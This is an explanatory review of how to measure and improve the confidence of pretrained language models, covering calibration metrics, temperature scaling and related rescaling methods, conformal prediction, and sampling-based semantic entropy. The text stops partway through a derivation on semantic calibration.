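# Uncertainty methods for pretrained language models: rescaling and sampling compared with fitted posteriors

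## What a language model's uncertainty is and what can be changed without retraining

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and these are the most direct sign of how uncertain the model is. They can mislead, because a model may assign 99% probability to a wrong answer. Researchers in uncertainty quantification try to give each answer a confidence that a user can act on. Most people who need such a confidence did not train the model they use and cannot afford to retrain it, so much of the field concerns what they can do after training.

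### From scores to probabilities

At each step the network computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Option k, with logit z_k, gets

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

so every probability is positive and together they sum to one. Three options with logits 2, 1 and 0 get about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits matter, and adding 5 to all three changes nothing.

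On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can apply the softmax to only the logits of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". The largest of the four probabilities is the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence in a written-out answer is harder to measure, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the sentence gets longer, and because several wordings of the same answer split the probability. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice", which should get the same confidence as answers to a question about Shakespeare. A model can therefore have sound probabilities for the next token and poor ones for the meaning of its answer, or the reverse.

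### Measuring whether a confidence is any good

A confidence is calibrated if it agrees with accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, the probability of being right, given confidence p, should equal p for every p between 0 and 1. No finite test can check this exactly, because confidences rarely repeat. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the n answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

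ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|.

The number of bins is a convention. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten, while *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses fifteen. Lamb and colleagues prefer bins that each hold the same number of answers, since a nearly empty bin gives a noisy estimate. Because binning varies, ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

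Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is calculated without bins, as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A correct answer given 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that the expected NLL is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The Brier score penalizes confident errors less severely. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some papers, including Samplawski and colleagues', instead sum the squared error over all the options, which doubles the score on two-option questions.

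AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them does not change it.

The table shows how much the two kinds of measure can differ. Two invented methods, A and B, score the same ten answers to two-option questions, seven of which are correct.

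| Answer | Right? | Confidence from A | Confidence from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 3 | yes | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 4 | yes | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 5 | yes | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 7 | yes | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 8 | no | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 9 | no | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 10 | no | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.62 | 1.00 |
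| **NLL** (lower is better) | | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Method A puts 0.80 on five answers, of which four are right, and 0.60 on five, of which three are right. Accuracy equals confidence in both bins, so its ECE is zero. Its ranking is poor, though. There are 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and A puts the right one ahead in only 8, with 10 ties. Method B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its average confidence is 0.96 when its accuracy is 0.70. (A method that gave 0.70 to all ten answers would also have an ECE of zero, and it would be useless for telling them apart.)

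Real models can look like method B. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports strong ranking together with high ECE in open models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. The high ECE doesn't matter to someone who sends the least certain tenth of answers to a human checker, because that requires only the ranking. It does matter to someone who acts whenever confidence passes 95%, because that requires the confidence values to be accurate.

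Researchers differ on which measure to report. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures only ranking, because its two signals, the confidence the model states in words and the rate of agreement among several answers, can't be dependably read as probabilities. Lamb and colleagues object that ranking alone gives an incomplete picture of reliability, and they are right for anyone who reads the confidence as a probability.

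### Why fine-tuning on little data inflates confidence

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which only continues text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. It either teaches the model to follow instructions, which produces an instruct model, or fits it to one task. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory because the usual optimisers also store two running averages per weight.

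Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. It freezes each original weight matrix W0 and trains a pair of thin matrices, A and B, beside it. A layer with input a then computes

h = W0·a + B·A·a.

If W0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, and together they hold 65,536. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, trained roughly 6 million adapter parameters this way in Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. That is less than a thousandth of the model's 7 billion parameters.

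Six million parameters are still enough to fit a few hundred examples, which causes the overconfidence. Training lowers NLL on the training examples. Guo and colleagues explain that once the model gets nearly all of them right, it can lower NLL further only by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps pushing the logits further apart. This also spreads the logits on new questions, including the ones the model answers wrongly. Accuracy need not fall as a result. In one of Guo and colleagues' image classifiers, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse.

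Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on the small version of Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions with two options each. After 5,000 steps, the model was right 67.4% of the time, with an ECE of 31.2 percentage points and an NLL of 3.15. Assigning 50% to each option would give an NLL of 0.69, so the model's probabilities were much worse than uniform ones by this measure, even though it picked the right option more often than chance.

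Samplawski and colleagues found the same pattern in a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning on small Winogrande raised its accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0%, but also raised its NLL from 1.66 to 2.61. Fine-tuning was not the whole cause, since the model was already overconfident before it, when its accuracy was at chance. The fine-tuned model's ECE fell as the training data increased, from 0.264 with 160 examples to 0.227 with 640, 0.170 with 2,558, and 0.053 with 10,234.

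Part of that trend may come from repetition. Their default run is 5,000 steps of four examples each, or 125 passes over the smallest set and about two over the largest. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) supports this, reporting an ECE of 0.204 for a model that had memorised its training examples too heavily, against 0.145 for a normally fine-tuned one. The problem can disappear with enough data. On a task about logic circuits with 10,000 training examples, Samplawski and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 38.7% to 84.2% and NLL fall from 2.01 to 0.29.

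Instruction tuning also harms calibration, though it uses far more data. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, measured a significant loss of calibration in several open models after instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found instruct models worse calibrated than base models whatever chat format the researchers used. Most users only use the instruct model, so their model is miscalibrated before they change anything.

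### One setting of the weights, or many

Ordinary training returns one setting of the weights, θ. Many other settings would fit the training data D about as well, and they would disagree on new questions. Bayesian methods try to keep track of all of them. The posterior is a probability distribution over weights given the training data, and by Bayes' rule

P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) · P(θ).

The first factor on the right is how well the weights explain the data. The second, the prior, is how plausible they were beforehand. It is usually a bell curve centred on zero, which has the same effect as the common training penalty on large weights. To predict, a Bayesian method draws S settings θ_1, …, θ_S from the posterior and averages their probabilities:

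P(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) · Σ_s P(y | x, θ_s).

This is the Bayesian model average. Samplawski and colleagues use ten draws, which for most methods means running the network ten times per question.

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for networks of this size. Even a Gaussian approximation over 6 million adapter parameters would need a table of 36 trillion entries to record how each parameter varies with every other. Every practical method therefore uses a cruder approximation, and the methods differ mainly in what they leave out.

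A single set of probabilities mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more data could remove. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, give the examples of niche technical knowledge and events that happened after training. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the world itself, as when a prompt for a story has many equally good continuations.

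If two draws from the posterior both give 50% to "yes" on a yes-or-no question, they agree, so the doubt is aleatoric. If one draw gives 99% to "yes" and the other 99% to "no", their average is also 50–50, but the doubt comes from not knowing which weights are right. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the draws is zero in the first case and about 0.64 in the second, out of a maximum of 0.69. Samplawski and colleagues use this difference to choose which examples to label.

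The draws limit how well the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. Settings that differ only in the adapter share the frozen W0, so they can all agree on a factual error stored there. Ou and colleagues argue that the two-way division is too crude for language models, because the two kinds mix as the model generates each token from the previous ones. They instead sort uncertainty by whether it enters through the input, the weights, the token probabilities or the procedure that picks tokens.

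### Two temperatures, and the word "post-hoc"

Dividing every logit by a number T before the softmax changes how sharp the probabilities are. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from before, T = 2 lowers the top option from 67% to 51%, and T = 0.5 raises it to 87%. The order of the options never changes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes two different uses of this formula.

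The calibration temperature is the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled questions, and it is used to correct the model's confidence. Users set the sampling temperature by hand, without labels, to make generated text more or less varied. A sampling temperature that produces pleasant prose, such as 0.7, may not give calibrated confidence. The same temperature can serve both purposes, as when Lamb and colleagues fit one on labelled data and then generate answers with it.

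Researchers apply "post-hoc" to methods that start after training has ended, but they do not agree on what else the term implies. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the Laplace approximation, which estimates a posterior around weights that are already trained. The method leaves those weights unchanged, and the paper notes that it works even on a network downloaded off the shelf. But it also needs the curvature of the training loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Computing that takes gradients and a pass over the training data, which someone who downloads a network often cannot access.

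Temperature scaling is a much lighter post-hoc method. It fits a calibration temperature using the model's outputs and a set of labelled questions that the model did not train on. Logits are not required, because Mattei and Loureiro show that the logarithms of the probabilities give the same result. Yang and colleagues point out that the Laplace approximation can do without a separate labelled set, which helps when examples are scarce. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) can also start from a finished model, but it requires further training steps and collects snapshots of the weights along the way.

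Papers therefore differ on which methods they call "post-hoc". Ou and colleagues reserve the term for methods that update no parameters, and they classify SWAG as full training. They classify the Laplace approximation for LoRA adapters as fine-tuning, presumably because the adapter must be trained first, but Yang and colleagues and Samplawski and colleagues call it post-hoc. It is safer to check whether each method needs gradients, labels or the original training data than to rely on the term.

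It is more useful to order the methods by how deeply they reach into the model. The shallowest only rescale the output probabilities. Next, a user can sample several answers to one question and see how far they agree. A third option is to train a small separate model, often called a probe, to predict whether an answer is right from the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the answer). The remaining methods involve the weights. One adds random noise to them and averages the resulting predictions, with a search to set the amount of noise. Another measures the curvature of the loss and uses it to set how much each weight may vary. The deepest methods, which include SWAG, train the model further. The amount of computation does not follow the same order. Fitting a calibration temperature takes a single run over a labelled set, while sampling ten answers multiplies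 the computation needed for generation by about ten for every question.

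## Rescaling the output with one fitted temperature

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence with a single number, the calibration temperature T. With the logits z divided by T, option k gets

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

For example, a question might have four options with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's original probabilities. At T = 2, the top option's probability falls from 0.83 to 0.58, and the probabilities of the other three rise by a total of 0.25.

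| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| B | 2 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| C | 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| D | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. Guo and colleagues made it popular for neural networks in 2017.

### Choosing T

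Researchers fit T on a set of labelled questions called the calibration set. They run the model on it once, store the logits and search for the T with the lowest NLL.

Suppose a model answers two-option questions, the logit of its chosen option always exceeds the other option's by 4, and it is right 80% of the time. Its confidence is 98% on every question, and its NLL is 0.82. At a T of about 2.9, the gap between the logits shrinks from 4 to 1.4, the confidence becomes 80%, and the NLL falls to 0.50, which is lower than at any other T.

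Mattei and Loureiro prove that the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so any standard one-dimensional search will find the T that minimizes it. At that T, the actual loss on the labelled answers equals the loss that the model's own probabilities imply. In the example, probabilities of 98% and 2% imply an average loss of 0.09, far below the actual 0.82. At T = 2.9, both losses are 0.50. An alternative called expectation consistency chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy.

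The fit breaks down if the model gets every calibration question right, which can easily happen with a small set of easy questions. The NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit pushes confidence towards 100% on every answer. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of T below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence. Otherwise, a small calibration set is less of a problem than for most fitted models, because a single parameter is unlikely to overfit. Lamb and colleagues refit T for each model and each dataset. They argue that this is ordinary practice, since adapting a model with LoRA also requires a small dataset from the new domain.

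For one multiple-choice question, a higher T always spreads the probabilities more evenly. Its effect on written answers is less predictable, because in practice the model applies T to each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro construct a toy language whose texts are two tokens long, each token being 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 51%. After a 1, the second token is close to a coin flip, but after a 0 it is almost certainly another 0. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first token 0 more often, so the second token is more often nearly certain, and the entropy of the whole text falls slightly, from 1.077 to 1.053. Whether real language models show the same effect is an open question.

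### What a temperature cannot change

Since T never changes the order of the options, it can't lower the model's accuracy, but it can't raise it either.

Whether T can change the ranking of answers to different questions depends on what it rescales. Some models supply only one number per answer, as when a model writes that it is 95% sure. There are no option logits to divide, but Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use a trick that recovers them. They treat "correct" and "incorrect" as two options with probabilities s and 1 − s. The logarithms of these probabilities can stand in for the logits, and dividing them by T gives

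s_T = sigmoid((1/T) · log(s / (1 − s))),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). At T = 3, a stated confidence of 95% becomes 73%. A higher s always gives a higher s_T, so the answers stay in the same order and the AUROC is the same for every T. A confidence of exactly 50% also stays where it is. If a model is right on only 40% of the answers to which it gives 90%, no temperature can bring their confidence below 50%.

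This matters for selective prediction, in which a system keeps the answers whose confidence passes a threshold and leaves the rest to a person. Luo and colleagues tested selective prediction on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, using Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and ignored confidence. They looked for a threshold above which 75% of answers would be right. They found none on 1,272 validation questions, because even answers with a stated confidence of 100% were right only 66.6% of the time.

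Temperature scaling gave a T of 47.9 and lowered the highest confidence from 100% to 62%. The answers now at 62% were the same ones that had been at 100%, so their accuracy was still 66.6%. The rescaled confidences were better calibrated, but they were no better for choosing which answers to keep. The size of T depends heavily on how a stated confidence of 100% is handled. Its logit is infinite, so it has to be replaced by a slightly smaller value. The 62% cap implies a replacement about 10⁻¹⁰ below 1, and a value further below 1 would have given a smaller T.

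Luo and colleagues also trained two models with rewards that took confidence into account. One reward included a penalty based on the Brier score, and the other favoured ranking right answers above wrong ones. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the Brier version had an ECE of 0.05 and the ranking version 0.24. But among the most confident tenth of answers, the Brier version was right 53.5% of the time and the ranking version 66.0%. A user who wants to withhold doubtful answers would therefore prefer the ranking version, despite its worse ECE.

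The MedQA test of these two models is much weaker evidence. The ranking version met the 75% target on the test questions, with 78.9% right, and the Brier version missed it, with 72.2%. But the thresholds were so strict that these figures come from only about 38 and 18 answers, respectively.

When T rescales the logits of several options, the order of answers across questions can change. Consider two questions, each with four options:

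| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 3, 2.5, −10, −10 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The first answer starts with the higher probability, but it falls below the second as T rises. The first has three competing options that all gain probability, while the second has only one serious competitor and can't fall much below one half until T is very large. A threshold of 0.5 would keep both answers at T = 1 but only the second at T = 2. Temperature scaling on option logits can therefore change the AUROC and which answers are withheld. These changes may help or hurt, since T is fitted to minimize NLL rather than to improve the ranking.

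### Corrections with more freedom

Platt scaling adds a second parameter. It replaces a confidence s with

sigmoid(a · log(s / (1 − s)) + b),

where a does the work of 1/T and b shifts every answer up or down. The shift solves the problem of the fixed point at 50%, so a model that is right on 40% of its "90%" answers can end up with a confidence of 40%. As long as a is positive, the ranking stays the same, and the selective-prediction result applies here too.

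Isotonic regression sorts the calibration answers by confidence and fits the closest step function that never decreases, without assuming a formula. If four equal groups of answers, in order of rising confidence, have accuracies of 50%, 70%, 60% and 90%, the middle two are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both 65%. It can correct a model that is overconfident at the top of its range and underconfident in the middle, which a single temperature can't do, but it needs more labels to do so reliably. Pooling can create ties, which can change the AUROC slightly, but it never reverses the order of two answers.

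For several options at once, matrix scaling replaces z/T with Wz + b, where W is a square matrix and b is a list of shifts. Dirichlet calibration does the same with log-probabilities in place of logits. Four options require fitting 20 numbers. The 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would require more than 16 billion, about twice the number of weights in the 8-billion-parameter model. These methods can also change which option has the highest probability. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of this kind that never does, whatever the logits. A more flexible method must therefore be nonlinear to avoid risking accuracy.

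One nonlinear method lets the temperature vary with the input. A small network takes the question, or the model's activations on it, and outputs a temperature T for that question alone. The chosen option stays the same because each T is positive. But two answers with the same original confidence can get different corrected confidences, so this method can in principle repair a poor ranking.

More flexible rescaling doesn't always beat a single fitted temperature. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives some evidence from a different task, in which a small "draft" model proposes tokens for a larger model to check, and the aim is to make the two models' probabilities agree. Networks that predicted a temperature from the activations scored within 1% of one fitted temperature in all three settings tested, and full matrices did slightly worse. This shows that one temperature can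 do about as well as more flexible methods when the mismatch is much the same for every token. It is little evidence about cases where the error differs between kinds of question.

### Answer sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction also uses held-out labels, but it gives a set of possible answers instead of a corrected confidence, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one.

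In the simplest version, a researcher who wants 90% coverage takes, say, 99 labelled questions and records the probability the model gave to each correct option. The tenth-lowest of these probabilities becomes the cutoff. For a new question, the set contains every option with a probability at or above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.12, a question whose options have probabilities 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08 gets a set of three options.

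The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though poor probabilities lead to larger and less useful sets. It does require the new questions to resemble the held-out ones, as if someone had shuffled them all together and drawn the 99 at random. It also applies only on average, so coverage of 99% on easy questions and 81% on an equal number of hard ones would satisfy a 90% guarantee.

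### Opposite errors that cancel out

Calibration measures have the same weakness. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to 200 two-option questions, 100 about history and 100 about law. It answers 80 of the history questions and 60 of the law questions correctly. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero and the best temperature is 1. Yet it is underconfident about history and overconfident about law, and any T that improved calibration on one subject would worsen it on the other.

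Comparing subjects reveals the problem only if someone already suspects that the subject matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such groups without naming them in advance. For each question, they compute an error by subtracting the model's confidence from 1 if the answer is right or from 0 if it is wrong. A single error is mostly noise, so they average it over similar questions. To decide which questions are similar, they train a small network on the language model's activations. The network places questions near each other so that the local averages are as far from zero as possible, with a penalty on neighbourhoods too small to average over. Questions with a local average below −0.05 form the overconfident region, and those with one above 0.05 form the underconfident region.

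They applied this to twelve base models, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, on four datasets. Three were multiple-choice exams, and in the fourth the model judged which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. They compared a smoothed version of ECE in the worse of the two regions with its value on the whole test set. In 18 of the 48 pairs of model and dataset, the region's error was at least 0.06 higher, and the region contained 41% of the test questions on average in those pairs. In several other pairs, the gap was close to zero.

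A search for the worst region tends to find one even in noise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore picked six pairs with moderate or strong effects and repeated the procedure 20 times on each with shuffled training labels. For Ministral-3-14B on the preference data, the gap was 0.117 with the real labels and zero with the shuffled ones. For Qwen3-8B on the same data, it was 0.135 and 0.063, so perhaps half of that gap comes from the search. Some regions are also tiny. The smallest Gemma model has a gap of 0.110 on MMLU-Pro, one of the exam datasets, but the region holds only 0.7% of the test questions, about eight. These checks still support the basic finding, though individual gaps need to be interpreted with some care.

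Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both lowered the overall error. Within the regions their effect was inconsistent, and they often worsened confidence that had been about right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tried a local correction, which adjusts each confidence by the average error in its neighbourhood. This reduced the error in both regions and did not worsen it elsewhere. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this method, because the correction uses the same estimate that defines the regions. The correction also needs the model's activations and far more labels than fitting one temperature does (the datasets had between about 12,000 and 193,000 examples). The study did not include instruct models.

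### Fitting the temperature on the wrong data

If the best temperature differs between kinds of question, a T fitted on one kind may be wrong for another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They tested four open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and general knowledge. The models had been trained on human preferences, which tends to make models overconfident. For each model, they fitted T once on questions of the same kind as the test questions and once on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with written responses.

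They also proposed CALM, which fits the correction and the model together. It gives each token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and shift, in place of a single T. Training has two levels. The lower level adjusts a LoRA adapter so that the model does well on labelled training examples. The upper level adjusts the multipliers and shifts to make the model's probabilities more spread out on held-out inputs, without using their labels. On its own, the upper level would push every answer towards a uniform guess, but the lower level limits this. An exact solution would need second derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation for models of this size. CALM instead takes 20 ordinary training steps to estimate how far the adapter is from its optimum, then updates the adapter, multipliers and shifts in a direction that improves both objectives.

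The table gives the ECE on the multiple-choice test, with the fitted temperature in brackets. "Matched" means the fitting data were also multiple-choice questions, and "mismatched" means they came from Alpaca.

| Model | No correction | Temperature, matched | Temperature, mismatched | CALM, matched | CALM, mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 (2.18) | 0.251 (0.53) | 0.175 | 0.105 |
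| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 (1.42) | 0.095 (0.85) | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 (1.98) | 0.061 (1.48) | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 (6.44) | 0.274 (2.00) | 0.253 | 0.082 |

With mismatched data, temperature scaling did worse than no correction on two of the four models. For Llama and Vicuna, the fitted T was below 1, so it raised the confidence of models that were already overconfident. This is a harsh test, because Alpaca differs from the exam questions in both format and subject. A T fitted on medical questions might work better on legal ones. But a general-purpose assistant gets questions of every kind, and its developer can't fit a separate T for each.

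CALM did better than temperature scaling on mismatched data for three of the four models, but this result is less reliable than it looks in the table. When Jin and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, Mistral's ECE averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121, so the 0.082 in the table came from a lucky run. Llama's results varied almost as much. Unlike temperature scaling, CALM can also change the answers, and for Mistral at least, better calibration came with a drop in accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. A version with one shared multiplier and one shared shift kept Mistral's accuracy at 59.9%, but its ECE was 0.314, hardly better than with no correction.

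Surprisingly, CALM's results for Llama and Mistral are much worse with matched data than with mismatched data. This is probably because the adapter trained on a small set of multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning on little data inflates confidence.

Jin and colleagues also tested written answers, training on one set of trivia questions and testing on another. CALM lowered the average calibration error of the four models from 0.085 to 0.067, but they did not include temperature scaling in this comparison. On the multiple-choice test, a temperature fitted on matched data has a lower ECE than either version of CALM for all four models. It also does not reduce accuracy, and it takes less than a minute to fit, compared with about two hours for CALM. On this evidence, someone who can label a few hundred questions of the kind the model will face has little reason to use a more elaborate method.

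## Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning

Every correction in the previous section needs labelled questions. Without labels, one can ask the model the same question several times and see how far the answers agree. Because the same answer can be worded differently, semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring agreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the idea in 2023. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a way of detecting made-up answers.

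### From ten answers to one number

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, use a simple version with four steps:

1. Draw k answers at a sampling temperature above zero, so that they can differ.
2. Compare every pair of answers with an entailment model, a small network that estimates how likely one text is to imply another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other with a probability above 0.5.
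3. Estimate each group's probability p_c as its share of the k answers.
4. Calculate the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ_c p_c · log p_c.

Two answers belong in the same group only if each implies the other, because one may be more specific. "Born in Ohio in 1950" implies "born in Ohio", but not the other way around, so the two answers go in separate groups.

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times and gives "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once, in various wordings. The groups have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

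H = −(0.6 · log 0.6 + 0.3 · log 0.3 + 0.1 · log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, 2.30 nats. The share of the largest group, 0.6, can also serve as a confidence, but it ignores how the other answers are spread. If the remaining four answers named four different cities, the share would still be 0.6, while the entropy would rise to 1.23 nats.

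Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If the true probability of "Canberra" is 0.6, its share in ten answers has a standard error of 0.15, which falls to 0.07 with fifty answers. About 60% of the time, ten answers also miss a meaning that has a 5% probability.

The 2024 version doesn't simply count answers. It weights them by the probabilities the model gives them. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, set out one form of the calculation. They add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in answer i to get ℓ_i, and give the answer the weight

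P_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j).

A group's probability is the sum of its answers' weights, so the largest group can differ from the one found by counting answers. If the six "Canberra" answers are full sentences with probability 0.05 each, the three "Sydney" answers are single words with probability 0.20 each, and "Melbourne" has 0.10, the groups get 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The entropy is still 0.90, but "Sydney" now leads because its answers are shorter. The formula also counts a likely wording twice, since the model draws it more often and each copy gets a larger weight. Plain counting avoids both problems and works even when the model returns only text.

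### Errors that the model repeats

Now suppose the model answers "Sydney" all ten times. The answers form one group, so the entropy is zero and the confidence is 100%, just as they would be if all ten answers were "Canberra". Drawing another hundred answers is unlikely to help. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, so it can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

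Unanimous errors limit how well entropy can rank answers. Their entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so they can at best tie with correct answers, and a tie counts half towards the AUROC. If a fraction f of the errors are unanimous, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − f/2, which is 0.75 when half of them are unanimous.

When the AUROC is known, the same formula gives an upper limit on the share of errors that are repeated in every sample. Pishehvar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect a small model's mistakes on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and obtained an AUROC of 0.871. This means that the sampled answers can have all agreed on the same wrong result in at most 26% of those mistakes. The share could be much higher on questions about common misconceptions, where the wrong answer appears often in the training text.

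Token probabilities could in principle reveal some repeated errors, as Pishehvar and colleagues point out, because a model may keep producing words to which it gives a low probability. They are unlikely to help much with short answers sampled at a temperature of 1. An answer with a probability of 50% would come up ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so a unanimous short answer almost always has a high probability. A very low sampling temperature, however, makes answers unanimous even when the model's probabilities are spread out.

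A high AUROC can also be misleading if semantic entropy only tracks how hard a question looks. Pishehvar and colleagues tested this on artificial arithmetic problems, where a rule that counted only digits and operations, without consulting a model, did as well as semantic entropy. On GSM8K, semantic entropy did much better than a difficulty measure based on the number of steps in the reference solution, even though that measure relied on a solution users would not have. The GSM8K result is therefore better evidence that disagreement between answers provides information beyond a question's apparent difficulty.

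### Why next-token training might calibrate meanings

A low entropy may be a good sign, but it doesn't measure how often the answer is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) take the largest group as the model's answer and study whether its share of the samples can be read as the probability that this answer is right. They call this share the semantic confidence. A semantically calibrated model is right, for example, on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

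Pretraining lowers the NLL of the next token and makes no use of groups of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration over these groups emerges anyway, because a miscalibrated model's loss would be easy to lower.

Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. Multiplying the probability of every wording in the largest group by 0.64, and then rescaling so that all probabilities sum to one, lowers the confidence to 60%. When the largest group is right, the loss rises by log(0.7/0.6) = 0.154. When it is wrong, the loss falls by log(0.4/0.3) = 0.288. The average change is

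0.6 · 0.154 − 0.4 · 0.288 = −0.023,

so the model does slightly better on these questions. Training should already have found such an easy improvement. The full argument has three steps, and only the first has a complete proof.

Nakkiran and colleagues first consider every adjustment that raises or lowers the probability of the largest group by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in that group. They prove that semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers the loss. This holds for any model, set of questions and way of grouping answers. They also prove an approximate version: a model is close to calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers the loss by much.

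The second step is the assumption that a base model has already made nearly all the improvements it could easily learn. This is much weaker than assuming that the model is as good as it could be. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports the weaker assumption. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the best-fitting network of a slightly larger size gains nothing from them. The support is only partial because real training may not find the best-fitting network.

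The third step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it can't directly lower the probability of every answer that means "Paris". It has to start with the first token. Let p be a token's original probability, g the chance that the finished answer will fall in the largest group if the model continues with that token, and a the multiplier, here 0.64. The adjusted probability of the token is proportional to

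p · (1 − g + a · g).

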